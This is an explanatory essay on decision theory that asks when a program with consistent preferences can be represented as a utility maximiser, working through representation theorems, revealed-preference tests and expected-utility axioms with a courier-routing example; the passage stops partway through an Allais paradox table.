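# Can algorithms with consistent preferences be represented as optimisers?

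## What does it mean to represent an algorithm as an optimiser?

To optimise is to find the option that does best by some measure. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists also use the word more loosely, describing a person, a firm or a program as maximising something when they have seen only a record of preferences or choices. To represent an algorithm as an optimiser is to supply the missing measure, an objective on which what the algorithm does scores highest.

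A representation theorem gives the conditions under which such an objective exists. Dean's lecture slides for economics students, *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, break a theorem of this kind into a data set, a model with an unobservable element, and conditions on the data that hold exactly when the model fits. Since utility can't be observed directly, we can test the model by checking whether the data meet those conditions.

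### The delivery program

Suppose a courier firm runs a program that sends each van to a depot by one of three routes.

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Total cost at €1 a minute | Total cost at €0.50 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | €4 | €34 | €19 |
| B | 20 | €9 | €29 | €19 |
| C | 35 | €10 | €45 | €27.50 |

A *preference relation* records which options are at least as good as which others to the chooser. The program strictly prefers A to C if A is at least as good as C but C is not at least as good as A. Two routes are equally good if each is at least as good as the other.

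If the firm values a driver's minute at one euro, it ranks B above A and A above C. This is a *complete ranking*, which mathematicians call a total preorder. It compares every pair and is transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. At fifty cents a minute, the ranking is still complete, with a tie at the top.

Suppose nobody has put a price on a minute. The program can still compare two routes when one is both faster and cheaper, so it ranks A and B above C, but it has no basis for comparing A with B. A and B form a *preference gap*, a pair of options that are neither ranked nor equally good. Preferences with gaps are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sorts gaps by how they could be resolved. Some have a single resolution that more information or reflection would reveal, as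 when the firm's accounts already contain a price for a minute but nobody has looked. Others could be resolved in several ways, and some cannot be resolved at all.

A gap differs from a tie in how it responds to a small improvement. Let A+ be route A on a day when the toll is ten cents lower. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. With a gap, A+ may still be neither better nor worse than B, since it is still slower and still cheaper. Assigning equal numbers to any two options with a gap between them would then give A and A+ the same number as B, although A+ is plainly better than A. *Why Not Subagents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an eater who has no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

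Another sort of data is a *choice function*, a rule that specifies which options the chooser picks from each set on offer. Because roads close, the program may face any of seven non-empty sets of routes, and its choice function covers all seven. Dean requires the chooser to pick at least one option from each set and lets it pick several, meaning that any of them would do.

A *utility function* assigns a real number to each option so that x's number is at least as high as y's exactly when x is at least as good as y. The number is therefore higher exactly when the option is preferred. If each minute is valued at one euro, B, A and C can be assigned 3, 2 and 1, or 100,000, −1 and −2, because only the order matters. Dean gives the example of a shopper whose choices can reveal that a chocolate bar has more utility than a packet of crisps, but says there is no point in designing a test of whether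 it has twice as much.

So far the program has made only one choice, but in practice it makes many over a day, receiving a traffic report, sending a van, then receiving another report. The sequence of observations and actions up to a given moment is a *history*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, after every history, including histories that never occur, such as one with a flood on route B in a dry year. *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter on artificial intelligence, describes a near equivalent, the agent function, which maps everything a system has observed so far to an action. For most systems, a table of this function would be infinite unless we limited the length of the observation sequences.

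### Three claims that sound alike

"The program is consistent, so it must be maximising something" can mean at least three things.

Representing an algorithm as an optimiser can mean that its preference ranking has a utility function. This is a claim about comparisons and numbers, and it can be true even if nobody chooses anything. Dean notes that a questionnaire could collect the preferences, including those over things the researcher could never provide.

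Representing an algorithm as an optimiser can also mean finding one fixed score u such that, from every set S of available options, the program picks exactly those with the largest u. If C(S) is the set of options it picks, then C(S) = argmax u(x) over the x in S. A program with a consistent ranking can fail this test. Suppose a courier program ranks route B over A and A over C, but always takes the second-best open route because rival couriers crowd the best one. With all three routes open it takes A, so A must outscore C. With B closed it takes C, so C must outscore A. No fixed score on routes can meet both requirements, even though the program's ranking has a utility function.

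An algorithm's choices can also fit a utility function when its preferences do not. If the program with no price on a minute chooses between A and B alphabetically, its choices fit the scores 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C. But its preferences still contain a gap between A and B, which no utility function can reproduce.

The most ambitious claim is that a whole policy is optimal for some objective. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) make this claim precise in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. Their observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer attributes an environment and a success event to the system, then asks whether any other policy would be more likely to achieve success at least once in that environment. The attributed environment represents what the system would have to believe, so it can differ from the real one. For example, a program that sends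 every van by route B might be optimal for prompt delivery in an imagined city where route B never jams.

A policy that makes the best choice for each van separately need not be optimal for the whole day. If each van on B slows the next one, ten vans that each take the fastest road may lose more time in total than ten vans split between A and B. An excellent policy can also include a choice that looks poor on its own, such as sending a van down the slow road early in the morning to report on the roadworks. *Intelligent Agents* calls this information gathering and counts it as part of rationality.

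The objective in this last claim need not be a sum of rewards. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of a history, and these numbers are summed over time, often with later steps discounted. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) shows that a decision problem can have optimal policies even when no reward function expresses the goal. Preferences over the results are enough if they have the right structure. When results are uncertain, the usual objective is *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Using it requires further assumptions.

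### Same outputs, different insides

These claims are only about the program's behaviour. An *as-if optimiser* is a system that behaves as if it were maximising some objective, whatever happens inside it. McGregor and colleagues deliberately use this notion. They take no position on whether a thermostat is truly an agent, but think it is worth having a theory of the sense in which even a thermostat behaves like one.

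*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines "optimiser" more strictly, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser by this definition, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. The paper grants that arguably every system, even a brick, has a "behavioural objective", which is the objective an observer would infer from its behaviour, but a bottle cap's behavioural objective may be simply to behave like a bottle cap.

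Two versions of the delivery program show the difference. Suppose the firm dispatches ten vans a day and receives one of four possible traffic reports before each. The search version takes the reports so far, estimates the minutes for routes A, B and C, adds the tolls, and returns the route with the lowest total. The table version has one row for every possible sequence of one to ten reports, which makes 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 rows, each listing a route. An engineer filled in the rows by running the search version overnight, and since then the table version has only looked up the row that matches the reports so far.

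The two versions have the same policy over those ten dispatches, so if one is optimal for some objective, the other is too, and we can't tell them apart by watching the vans. But only the search version is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The table, like the bottle cap, is the product of an earlier search and does not search itself.

The table has no row for an eleventh dispatch, but the search version still works. If the toll on B doubles, an engineer edits one number in the search version but may have to rewrite much of the table. Knowing a program's size can also help us tell which version it is without looking inside. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post on the same forum, starts from the fact that a table can pass any finite set of input-output tests. However well it is compressed, though, the table needs entries for every input it gets right, so it grows with the number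 of tests, while a program that computes the answer stays the same length. A program known to be only a few kilobytes long therefore can't contain 1.4 million rows.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes what a theorem might look like if it showed that programs that perform well, and are too short to be lookup tables, must do some kind of search. Such programs would have a model of the world, a planning module and a representation of values. The post offers neither a theorem nor a conjecture, because most of the terms still lack definitions. It also gives a difficult case, which is that following the left wall always leads to the end of a maze without loops and requires no planning. It is also unsettled whether search yields a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that it does, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary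 or sufficient.

Philosophers have drawn the same distinction for human minds. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, remark that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that does not make it one. Their better example is Sherlock Holmes, who takes a blow to the head and wakes with Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own preferences, and so his own dispositions to act. A representation theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, but they no longer describe his state of mind. Such a mind may be impossible, but ruling it out requires a psychological assumption that the theorem does not contain.

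Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, identify problems with both inferring goals from behaviour and looking for them in internal states. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for reaching cheese, so aimless wandering looks the same as determined pursuit. Someone who inspects a player's internal states must still decide whether the player aims to win the match or to win it by a margin. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. This bears on which goal, if any, to attribute to a system, but whether a given policy is optimal for a given objective in a given environment is a mathematical question, and its answer doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the description apt.

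### Optimum and maximal option

"Best" is also ambiguous when some options can't be compared. An *optimum* is at least as good as every other available option. A *maximal option* is one that no available option beats, though it may not be comparable with all of them. Every optimum is maximal. If the ranking is complete, every maximal option is also an optimum, so textbooks that assume completeness, including Dean's slides, can use "maximal" for both.

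For the delivery program with no price on a minute, an option can be maximal without being an optimum. A and B both beat C, and there is a gap between A and B. Nothing beats A or B, so both are maximal, but neither is an optimum because neither is at least as good as the other. The program can still act sensibly by taking either A or B and rejecting C. At fifty cents a minute, A and B tie, so both are optima and the program would again accept either. The two cases differ once the discounted route A+ is added. If A and B tie, only A+ remains acceptable, but if there is a gap between them, B remains acceptable too.

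Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, uses the same three-option pattern to argue that reasoning about a choice can be finished without an optimum. In his example, a man can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere. After reflecting as much as he can, the man ranks neither above the other and does not think them equal. Sen says that insisting he must have a complete ranking because it would help him decide begs the question. Sen treats Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks, as a different case, because one stack was very likely better and the ass could not work out which. Either stack was still better than starving.

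Three questions arise for the delivery program and for algorithms in general. When does a ranking, a choice function or a whole policy have a representation? If one exists, can we learn anything about the algorithm from it, or would any behaviour have had one? And what does success mean when there is no optimum, either because the leading options can't be compared or because every option has a better one?

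## When does a consistent ranking have a utility function?

The courier program that always takes the second-best open route has a complete ranking, but no fixed score reproduces its choices. Economists use Sen's properties α and β to identify the choice functions that a fixed score can reproduce when there are finitely many options.

Property α requires that if the program picks x from a set, it also picks x from any subset that contains x. Property β requires that if the program picks both x and y from a set, and picks y from a larger set containing the first, it also picks x from the larger set. Dean describes α as going "from large to small" and β as going "from small to large".

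The second-best program fails α, because it takes A when all three routes are open but C when only A and C are open. The program with no price on a minute fails β if it accepts every maximal option. It accepts both A and B when only those routes are open, but when the discounted route A+ is added, it accepts A+ and B and drops A. β requires it to keep A, because it accepted both A and B before and still accepts B. The program satisfies α, because an option that nothing beats in a large set is also unbeaten in any subset that contains it, so testing α alone would not reveal the preference gap.

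### From choices to a ranking

Any program that picks the highest-scoring options satisfies both properties. An option with the top score in a set also has the top score in any subset that contains it. If x and y tie for the top score in one set, then in any other set that contains both, either both have the top score or neither does.

The converse takes more work to prove. Dean first defines x as at least as good as y if the program picks x from the pair {x, y}. Any two options can be compared this way, because the program has to pick something from every pair.

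To show that the ranking is transitive, suppose x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, but x is not at least as good as z. What could the program pick from {x, y, z}?

- Picking x would violate α, because the program doesn't pick x from {x, z}.
- If it picked y, then by α it would pick y from {x, y}. It also picks x from that pair, so by β it would have to pick x from all three, which we have just ruled out.
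- If it picked z, then by α it would pick z from {y, z}. It also picks y from that pair, so by β it would have to pick y from all three, which we have also ruled out.

The program would have nothing left to pick, so the relation must be transitive.

The last step is to check that the program picks exactly the top-ranked options from every set. If it picks x from a set S, then by α it picks x from every pair in S that includes x, so x is at least as good as everything in S. Conversely, suppose x is at least as good as everything in S, and let y be something the program picks from S. By α it picks y from {x, y}. It also picks x from that pair, so by β it picks x from S.

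The proof uses choices from every pair and every triple. With 20 options, there are 1,048,575 non-empty sets but only 1,330 pairs and triples. A record that omits some of these pairs or triples can satisfy α and β even when no ranking fits the choices. For example, if we have only seen the program choose A over B, B over C and C over A, both properties hold trivially, but no ranking fits because the choices form a cycle.

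The congruence axiom deals with such records by restricting chains of choices. Suppose the program picked x when w was available, and picked w when y was available. Then x must be at least as good as y, and the same holds for longer chains. The axiom rules out any chain from x to y if the program has ever picked y and rejected x from the same set. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, credit Marcel Richter with proving that a complete ranking can reproduce the recorded choices exactly if and only if they satisfy this axiom. The result holds for any collection of sets and any kind of option.

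A chooser can fail α without being confused. Dean gives the example of a diner who orders steak tartare when the menu also has chicken and frogs' legs, but orders chicken when there are no frogs' legs. Perhaps the diner thinks a kitchen serving frogs' legs can be trusted with raw beef. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether a choice function is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. The second-best program has a sensible reason to avoid the best road. We could make it satisfy α by treating "A while B is open" and "A while B is closed" as different options. But if we gave the options new labels for every set, α and β would no longer rule anything out.

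### From a ranking to numbers

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, calls the result that turns a ranking into numbers "the fundamental theorem of utility" and treats it separately for countable and uncountable sets. A set is countable if we can list its members as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, so that each appears at a finite position. The whole numbers and the fractions are countable, but the real numbers are not.

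With finitely many options, we could score each one by counting the options below it. This fails for some infinite sets. If we rank the fractions by size, for example, every fraction has infinitely many below it. The solution is to give the options weights that add up to a finite total. Let xₙ have weight 2⁻ⁿ, so that the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and define

u(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n for which xₙ ranks below x.

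The sum is never more than 1. If x and y are equally good, then by transitivity the same options rank below both, so u(x) = u(y). If x ranks above y, then y and everything below it rank below x, so u(x) exceeds u(y) by at least the weight of y. Since the ranking compares every pair, these two cases show that u(x) is at least u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Every complete ranking of countably many options therefore has a utility function.

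The delivery program that values a minute at one euro ranks B above A and A above C. If we list the routes as A, B, C, their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which gives u(C) = 0, u(A) = 1/8 and u(B) = 5/8. Listing them as C, A, B instead gives u(C) = 0, u(A) = 1/2 and u(B) = 3/4, so the gaps between the numbers reflect only how we ordered the list.

*An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist* (Voorneveld and Weibull, 2016) uses a chocolate bar to explain a close variant. You break the bar in two and put one piece on the first option, then break the rest in two and put one piece on the second, and so on. An option's utility is the total weight of chocolate on it and on every other option that is no better.

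### What a program can compute

Calculating u(x) exactly from this sum could take infinitely many comparisons. Comparing x with the first n options gives u(x) to within 2⁻ⁿ, but if the utilities of two options match to a thousand decimal places, the options may be equally good or their utilities may differ at the next place.

The proof of the countable theorem in *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) avoids this problem by assigning numbers to the options one at a time. The first option gets 0. If a new option is exactly as good as an earlier one, it gets the same number. If it is better than all of them, it gets the highest number so far plus one, and if it is worse than all of them, it gets the lowest minus one. Otherwise it gets the midpoint between the lowest number among the better options and the highest number among the worse ones.

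Here is how this works for six routes that the delivery program ranks by total cost:

| Route, in order of arrival | Total cost | Position among earlier routes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €34 | first to arrive | 0 |
| B | €29 | best so far | 1 |
| C | €45 | worst so far | −1 |
| D | €32 | between A and B | 1/2 |
| E | €30 | between D and B | 3/4 |
| F | €34 | equally good as A | 0 |

The method never changes a utility after assigning it, so any two options are in the right order from the moment the later one arrives. Every utility is a rational number, since the method only copies, adds one, subtracts one and takes midpoints.

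Now suppose the comparison is computable, meaning that some program takes any two options, always halts, and outputs whether the first is at least as good as the second. If a program can also generate the list, then a program can compute u(x) in finitely many steps by inserting options until it reaches x. Conversely, a program that computes rational utilities can compare two options by comparing their utilities.

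A digital program reads and writes finite strings of symbols, which can represent a route, a chess move or the source code of another program. We can list all such strings by length, and alphabetically within each length. So whenever a program computes a complete ranking of these strings, another program can compute a utility function for that ranking, with exact rational values.

The second program may be too slow to use, though. The insertion method would have to place more than 10³⁰ shorter strings of zeros and ones before it reached any string of length 100. A utility that is easy to compute may exist for a particular ranking, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

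We also can't always establish that a program's ranking is consistent. If its comparisons contain a cycle of three strings, a search through all triples will eventually find it, but no general method can confirm that there is no cycle. For any program M, we can build a comparison rule that ranks strings by their position in the list, except that if M halts after exactly n steps, strings n, n+1 and n+2 form a cycle. To compare two strings, the rule only has to run M for as many steps as the earlier string's position, so it always gives an answer. This rule is consistent exactly when M never halts, so a general method for checking consistency could also be used to decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved is impossible.

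### A ranking with no utility function

A consistent ranking of an uncountable set may have no utility function. The standard example is the lexicographic ranking of pairs of real numbers, which is complete and transitive. It puts (a, b) above (c, d) if a is larger than c, and compares b and d only when a and c are equal. A firm might rank routes this way if it cared about safety first and used speed only to break ties.

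The lexicographic ranking, which compares pairs of real numbers by the first number and uses the second to break ties, has no utility function. Dean shows that this is true even if the second number can only be 1 or 2. Suppose there were a utility function u. For each real number a, the pair (a, 2) ranks above (a, 1), so there is an interval between u(a, 1) and u(a, 2). If c is larger than a, then (c, 1) ranks above (a, 2), so the interval for c lies entirely above the interval for a, and no two intervals overlap. Every interval contains a rational number, so we can choose one from each and match every real number with a different rational number. But the rationals are countable and the reals are not, so u can't exist.

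The same rule applied to pairs of rational numbers does have a utility function, because there are only countably many such pairs. We can even write one down. List the rationals as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, and choose a function g that increases with b but always stays strictly between 0 and 1. Then let

u(qₘ, b) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all qₙ smaller than qₘ, plus 2⁻ᵐ × g(b).

This reserves an interval of length 2⁻ᵐ for the pairs that start with qₘ. The second number changes the utility only within that interval. The lengths add up to 1, so countably many intervals fit on the line without overlapping.

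A program can have a utility function without trading one quantity off against the other. Under this rule, no gain in b, however large, can make up for a loss in a. A weighted sum a + wb treats one unit of b as equal to w units of a, so it can't represent the ranking for any positive w. If a is a rational number between 0 and w, then (0, 1) scores w and (a, 0) scores only a, although the ranking puts (a, 0) first.

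A weighted sum can represent a ranking with tie-breaks when the quantities are whole numbers in a limited range. Suppose the delivery program minimises whole minutes and breaks ties by choosing the lower toll, and every toll is a whole number of cents below €100. Then minimising 10,000 × minutes + cents gives the same ranking. This looks like a price of €100 a minute, but the firm never chose that figure, and any higher price would give the same ranking.

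### Separability and continuity

Gerard Debreu's work on utility gives conditions for uncountable sets. One of these is separability. A complete ranking of a set X has a utility function if and only if it is separable, meaning that X has a countable subset D such that, whenever x ranks above y, x is at least as good as some d in D and that d is at least as good as y.

The lexicographic ranking of real pairs fails this condition. Any pair ranked between (a, 1) and (a, 2) must have a as its first coordinate, so D would need a different member for every real number a.

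Voorneveld and Weibull use an equivalent condition from Jean-Yves Jaffray. Whenever x ranks above y, D must contain two members, d above d′, with x at least as good as d and d′ at least as good as y. A countable subset is then enough because only the members of D need weights. As before, the nth member of D gets weight 2⁻ⁿ, and the utility of x is the sum of the weights of the members that rank below x. Everything in D below y is also below x, and d′ is below x but not below y, so x gets the higher number.

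Separability is hard to judge by intuition, and economists more often assume continuity. A ranking is continuous if, whenever x ranks above y, every option close enough to x also ranks above every option close enough to y. Debreu's theorem, as Dean states it, is that a complete, continuous ranking has a continuous utility function if the options form a separable metric space. In such a space, we can measure the distance between options, and some countable set of them comes arbitrarily close to every option. Pairs of real numbers form such a space, because pairs of rationals come arbitrarily close to all of them. The lexicographic ranking of these pairs is not continuous, because (1, 2) ranks above (1, 1), but lowering the first number of (1, 2) by any amount puts it below (1, 1).

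Continuity is sufficient for a utility function but not necessary. If the delivery program ranks vans only by whether they arrive by noon, the ranking jumps at noon and so is not continuous. The ranking still has a utility function, which gives 1 to every van that arrives by noon and 0 to every van that arrives after noon.

Programs can also work with real numbers indirectly. A finite string can represent a real number if it is a program that produces better and better rational approximations to it. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, study consumers who rank bundles of quantities given in this way. There are only countably many such quantities, so a utility function exists, but computing one is harder. The insertion method requires checking whether a new option is equally good as an earlier one, and in general no program can do this, because two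 sequences of approximations may agree for any number of steps and still separate later.

Richter and Wong assume only that a program can confirm that bundle x ranks above bundle y whenever it does. If x does not rank above y, the program may run forever. Their construction doesn't need to test for ties. Unless the consumer is indifferent between all bundles, it finds a list of rational bundles, no two equally good, such that one of them lies strictly between any two bundles of different rank. It matches this list, in order, with the rational numbers between 0 and 1. To find the utility of x, it keeps confirming which bundles on the list are better or worse than x, which gives upper and lower bounds that get closer and closer together. A ranking is computable in this sense exactly when it has a computable utility function. The utilities are real numbers that a program can approximate to any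 precision, rather than exact fractions.

These rankings are also always continuous, so no program can apply the lexicographic rule to real numbers given in this form, because to use the tie-break it would have to establish that two of them are exactly equal. However, Debreu's theorem does not always carry over to computable mathematics. *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) presents a case where it fails.

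### Finite purchase data

Shopping records usually contain less information than a choice function. They show the one bundle bought at each set of prices, but not which other bundles the buyer would have accepted. A utility function that gives every bundle the same number explains any such record, because it makes all the available bundles equally good. To test whether the buyer is maximising a utility function, we therefore have to assume something about their preferences, usually that more is better.

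Suppose a courier firm lets a program hire vans and bikes by the hour, in any fractions of an hour. Here are two possible programs over the same two days, with each bundle written as (van-hours, bike-hours):

| Day | Price of a van-hour | Price of a bike-hour | Program P hires | Program Q hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 | €2 | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| 2 | €2 | €1 | (1, 4) | (4, 1) |

On the first day, program Q spends €9 on the bundle (1, 4) when (4, 1) would have cost €6. It could have hired (4, 1) and spent the remaining €3 on extra hours, so if more is better, Q must strictly prefer (1, 4) to (4, 1). On the second day, it spends €9 on (4, 1) when (1, 4) would have cost €6, so it must strictly prefer (4, 1) to (1, 4). No utility function that increases with both quantities can explain both choices.

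Program P spends €6 on each of two days, and each day the bundle it hires on the other day would have cost €9. P can't afford the other bundle on either day, so its choices don't conflict.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. If a buyer purchases x when y costs no more, x must be at least as good as y. If y costs less, x must be strictly better. GARP rules out any chain of purchases in which each bundle must be at least as good as the next and the last must be strictly better than the first. P satisfies GARP, but Q violates it. With two goods, checking every pair of purchases is enough, but with three or more we also have to check longer chains.

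Any buyer who maximises a utility function that increases with every quantity satisfies GARP, since otherwise some bundle would have to score higher than itself. Afriat's theorem (1967) gives the converse. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, then an increasing utility function explains all of them. Dziewulski and colleagues prove it by finding a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t, such that for every two purchases s and t,

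uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (the cost of bundle s at prices t − the cost of bundle t at prices t).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought at t, and λₜ converts euros into utility at those prices. The utility of any other bundle is the smallest value, across all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ × (its cost at prices t − the cost of bundle t at prices t). For program P we can set both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1, because the inequality then only requires 0 ≤ 9 − 6. With v van-hours and b bike-hours, the utility is the smaller of v + 2b − 6 and 2v + b − 6. On the first day P can't afford any bundle with v + 2b above 6, so no affordable bundle has a utility above 0. The bundle it hires, (4, 1), has a utility of 0. The second day works the same way with the prices reversed.

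A computer can check GARP quickly because finding the u's and λ's is a linear programming problem. Experimenters use GARP to score how consistently people and language models choose.

The utility function from Afriat's theorem is also continuous and concave. Concave means that a mixture of two bundles scores at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of their scores. So if a buyer satisfies GARP, no finite set of purchases can rule out a concave utility function, though the buyer's actual preferences may not have that shape.

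A buyer who maximises utility can also violate GARP when goods come only in whole units. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a buyer purchases one unit of the first good when the prices are 3 and 2, and one unit of the second when the prices are 2 and 3. These choices violate GARP because the buyer takes the more expensive good each time. But if the buyer has 3 to spend and wants as many units as possible, both purchases are optimal, since 3 buys only one unit of either good and the leftover money has no use. Every maximiser again satisfies GARP if buyers can spend leftover money on something divisible, even something the observer doesn't see.

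The same approach works outside shopping. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, replace "more is better" with any agreed standard for when one option is plainly better than another. For the routes, the standard could be that faster and cheaper is better. A generalised version of GARP then tests whether some complete ranking respects the standard and explains the choices. The options can also be lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. For lotteries over money, a natural standard is that one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every sum, and a higher chance of reaching some sum. A program whose choices pass this test may still rank lotteries in a way that no expected utility function can represent.

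## What does expected utility add, and which consistent agents does it leave out?

The delivery program can rarely predict a route's travel time with certainty, so when it picks a route, it picks a lottery. Route B, for example, might have a 70% chance of taking 20 minutes and a 30% chance of taking 50. A utility function for lotteries only has to rank them in the program's order of preference. An expected utility function must also give each lottery a value equal to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

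We can't average numbers like this if they only record an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two lotteries, one with an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and one with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. If we raise the 5 to 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second lottery now has the higher average.

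### The four axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which rankings of lotteries have an expected utility function. They start with a finite set of outcomes and every lottery over them. The mixture pA + (1−p)C gives lottery A with probability p and lottery C otherwise, and only the overall probability of each outcome matters. A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B that A is strictly preferred to B, and A ∼ B that they are equally good.

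| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | The ranking compares every pair of lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | The ranking has no cycles. |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1−p)C ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of the better and worse lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one. |
| Independence | For every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C | Mixing the same thing into two lotteries never changes which is better. |

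*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads and the other a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. If you prefer apples to bananas, you should choose the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if it orders them by their expected utility under some function u on outcomes.

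### Building the utility function

Suppose the program ranks four outcomes for a parcel, from best to worst: morning delivery, evening delivery, next-day delivery and loss. We give morning delivery a utility of 1 and loss a utility of 0. By continuity, some lottery between these two is exactly as good as evening delivery. If that lottery has a 90% chance of morning delivery, evening delivery gets a utility of 0.9. If next-day delivery is as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of morning delivery, it gets 0.6.

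Only one percentage can work for each outcome, because a higher chance of morning delivery is always better. Compare an 80% chance of morning delivery with a 60% chance, where the parcel is otherwise lost. Both lotteries contain a 60% chance of morning delivery and a 20% chance of loss. They differ only in the remaining 20%, which is morning delivery in the first lottery and loss in the second. Independence lets us ignore the shared part, so the 80% chance is better.

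Now take an even chance of evening or next-day delivery. By independence, we can replace evening delivery with its equivalent lottery, and then do the same for next-day delivery, without making the whole any better or worse. This leaves only morning delivery and loss, and the chance of morning delivery is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

This is also the expected utility of the original lottery. We can reduce any lottery to a chance of morning delivery in the same way, and the program prefers a higher chance, so it ranks all lotteries by expected utility. It would prefer an 80% chance of morning delivery and a 20% chance of loss to the even chance of evening or next-day delivery, but it would not prefer a 70% chance of morning delivery and a 30% chance of loss.

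Conversely, any ranking by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Independence holds because mixing C into both options adds the same amount to their expected utilities and multiplies the difference between them by p, so their order stays the same. Continuity holds because, as p changes, the expected utility of a mixture moves smoothly from that of one option to that of the other.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had given loss 1 and morning delivery 5, each utility u would become 4u + 1, so evening delivery would get 4.6 and next-day delivery 3.4. The program's ranking of lotteries allows only changes of the form au + b with a positive. These are called positive affine transformations, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example. They preserve the ratios between differences, so on either scale the step from next-day to evening delivery is half the step from loss to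 next-day delivery. Squaring the utilities would keep the four outcomes in order, but the even chance of evening or next-day delivery would then have an expected utility of 0.585, below the 0.7 for a 70% chance of morning delivery.

We can't use utilities to compare how much two people care about their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that two people may have the same utilities for three holidays, even though one would be delighted with the best of them and the other thinks it is only the least bad.

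### Without continuity

Preferences that violate transitivity can form cycles, which no score can fit. If they violate completeness, they can have gaps, which may or may not expose an agent to exploitation. A program can violate either of the other two axioms, continuity and independence, and still have a complete ranking.

Suppose every trip ends in a crash, a late arrival or an arrival on time. A firm cares most about avoiding crashes, so its program ranks lotteries over these outcomes by the chance of avoiding a crash, and uses the chance of arriving on time only to break ties. Each chance is the expected value of a function on outcomes, so this rule is an example of lexicographic expected utility, which compares lotteries by a list of expected utilities in order of priority.

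The rule satisfies independence, because mixing two options with the same lottery shrinks the differences between them without reversing any. But it violates continuity. A late arrival ranks between a crash and an on-time arrival, yet no mixture of those two is exactly as good as a late arrival, because any chance of a crash makes the mixture worse, and with no chance of a crash it is better.

No expected utility function can represent these preferences. If arriving on time has utility 1, arriving late 0.9 and crashing 0, then a program that maximises expected utility would accept a 5% risk of crashing and a 95% chance of arriving on time over certainly arriving late. If arriving late had any other utility below 1, the program would still accept some risk of crashing. If probabilities can be any real numbers, no numerical score can represent the preferences, for the same reason that lexicographically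 ordered pairs of real numbers have no utility function. If the program only handles probabilities that are fractions of whole numbers, there are countably many lotteries, so some score can represent the preferences, but it is not an expected utility.

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that dropping continuity adds only lexicographic rules of this kind. With finitely many outcomes, any ranking that satisfies the other three axioms can be represented by a finite list of expected utilities compared in order.

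In defence of continuity, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the many people who say they would accept no chance of death, however small, to gain $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite a small risk of being hit by a car. The crash-averse firm faces the same difficulty. If parcels can sit safely in the depot and arrive late, it will never send out a van that has any chance of crashing.

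### Without independence

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that many people make and that violate independence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
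| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

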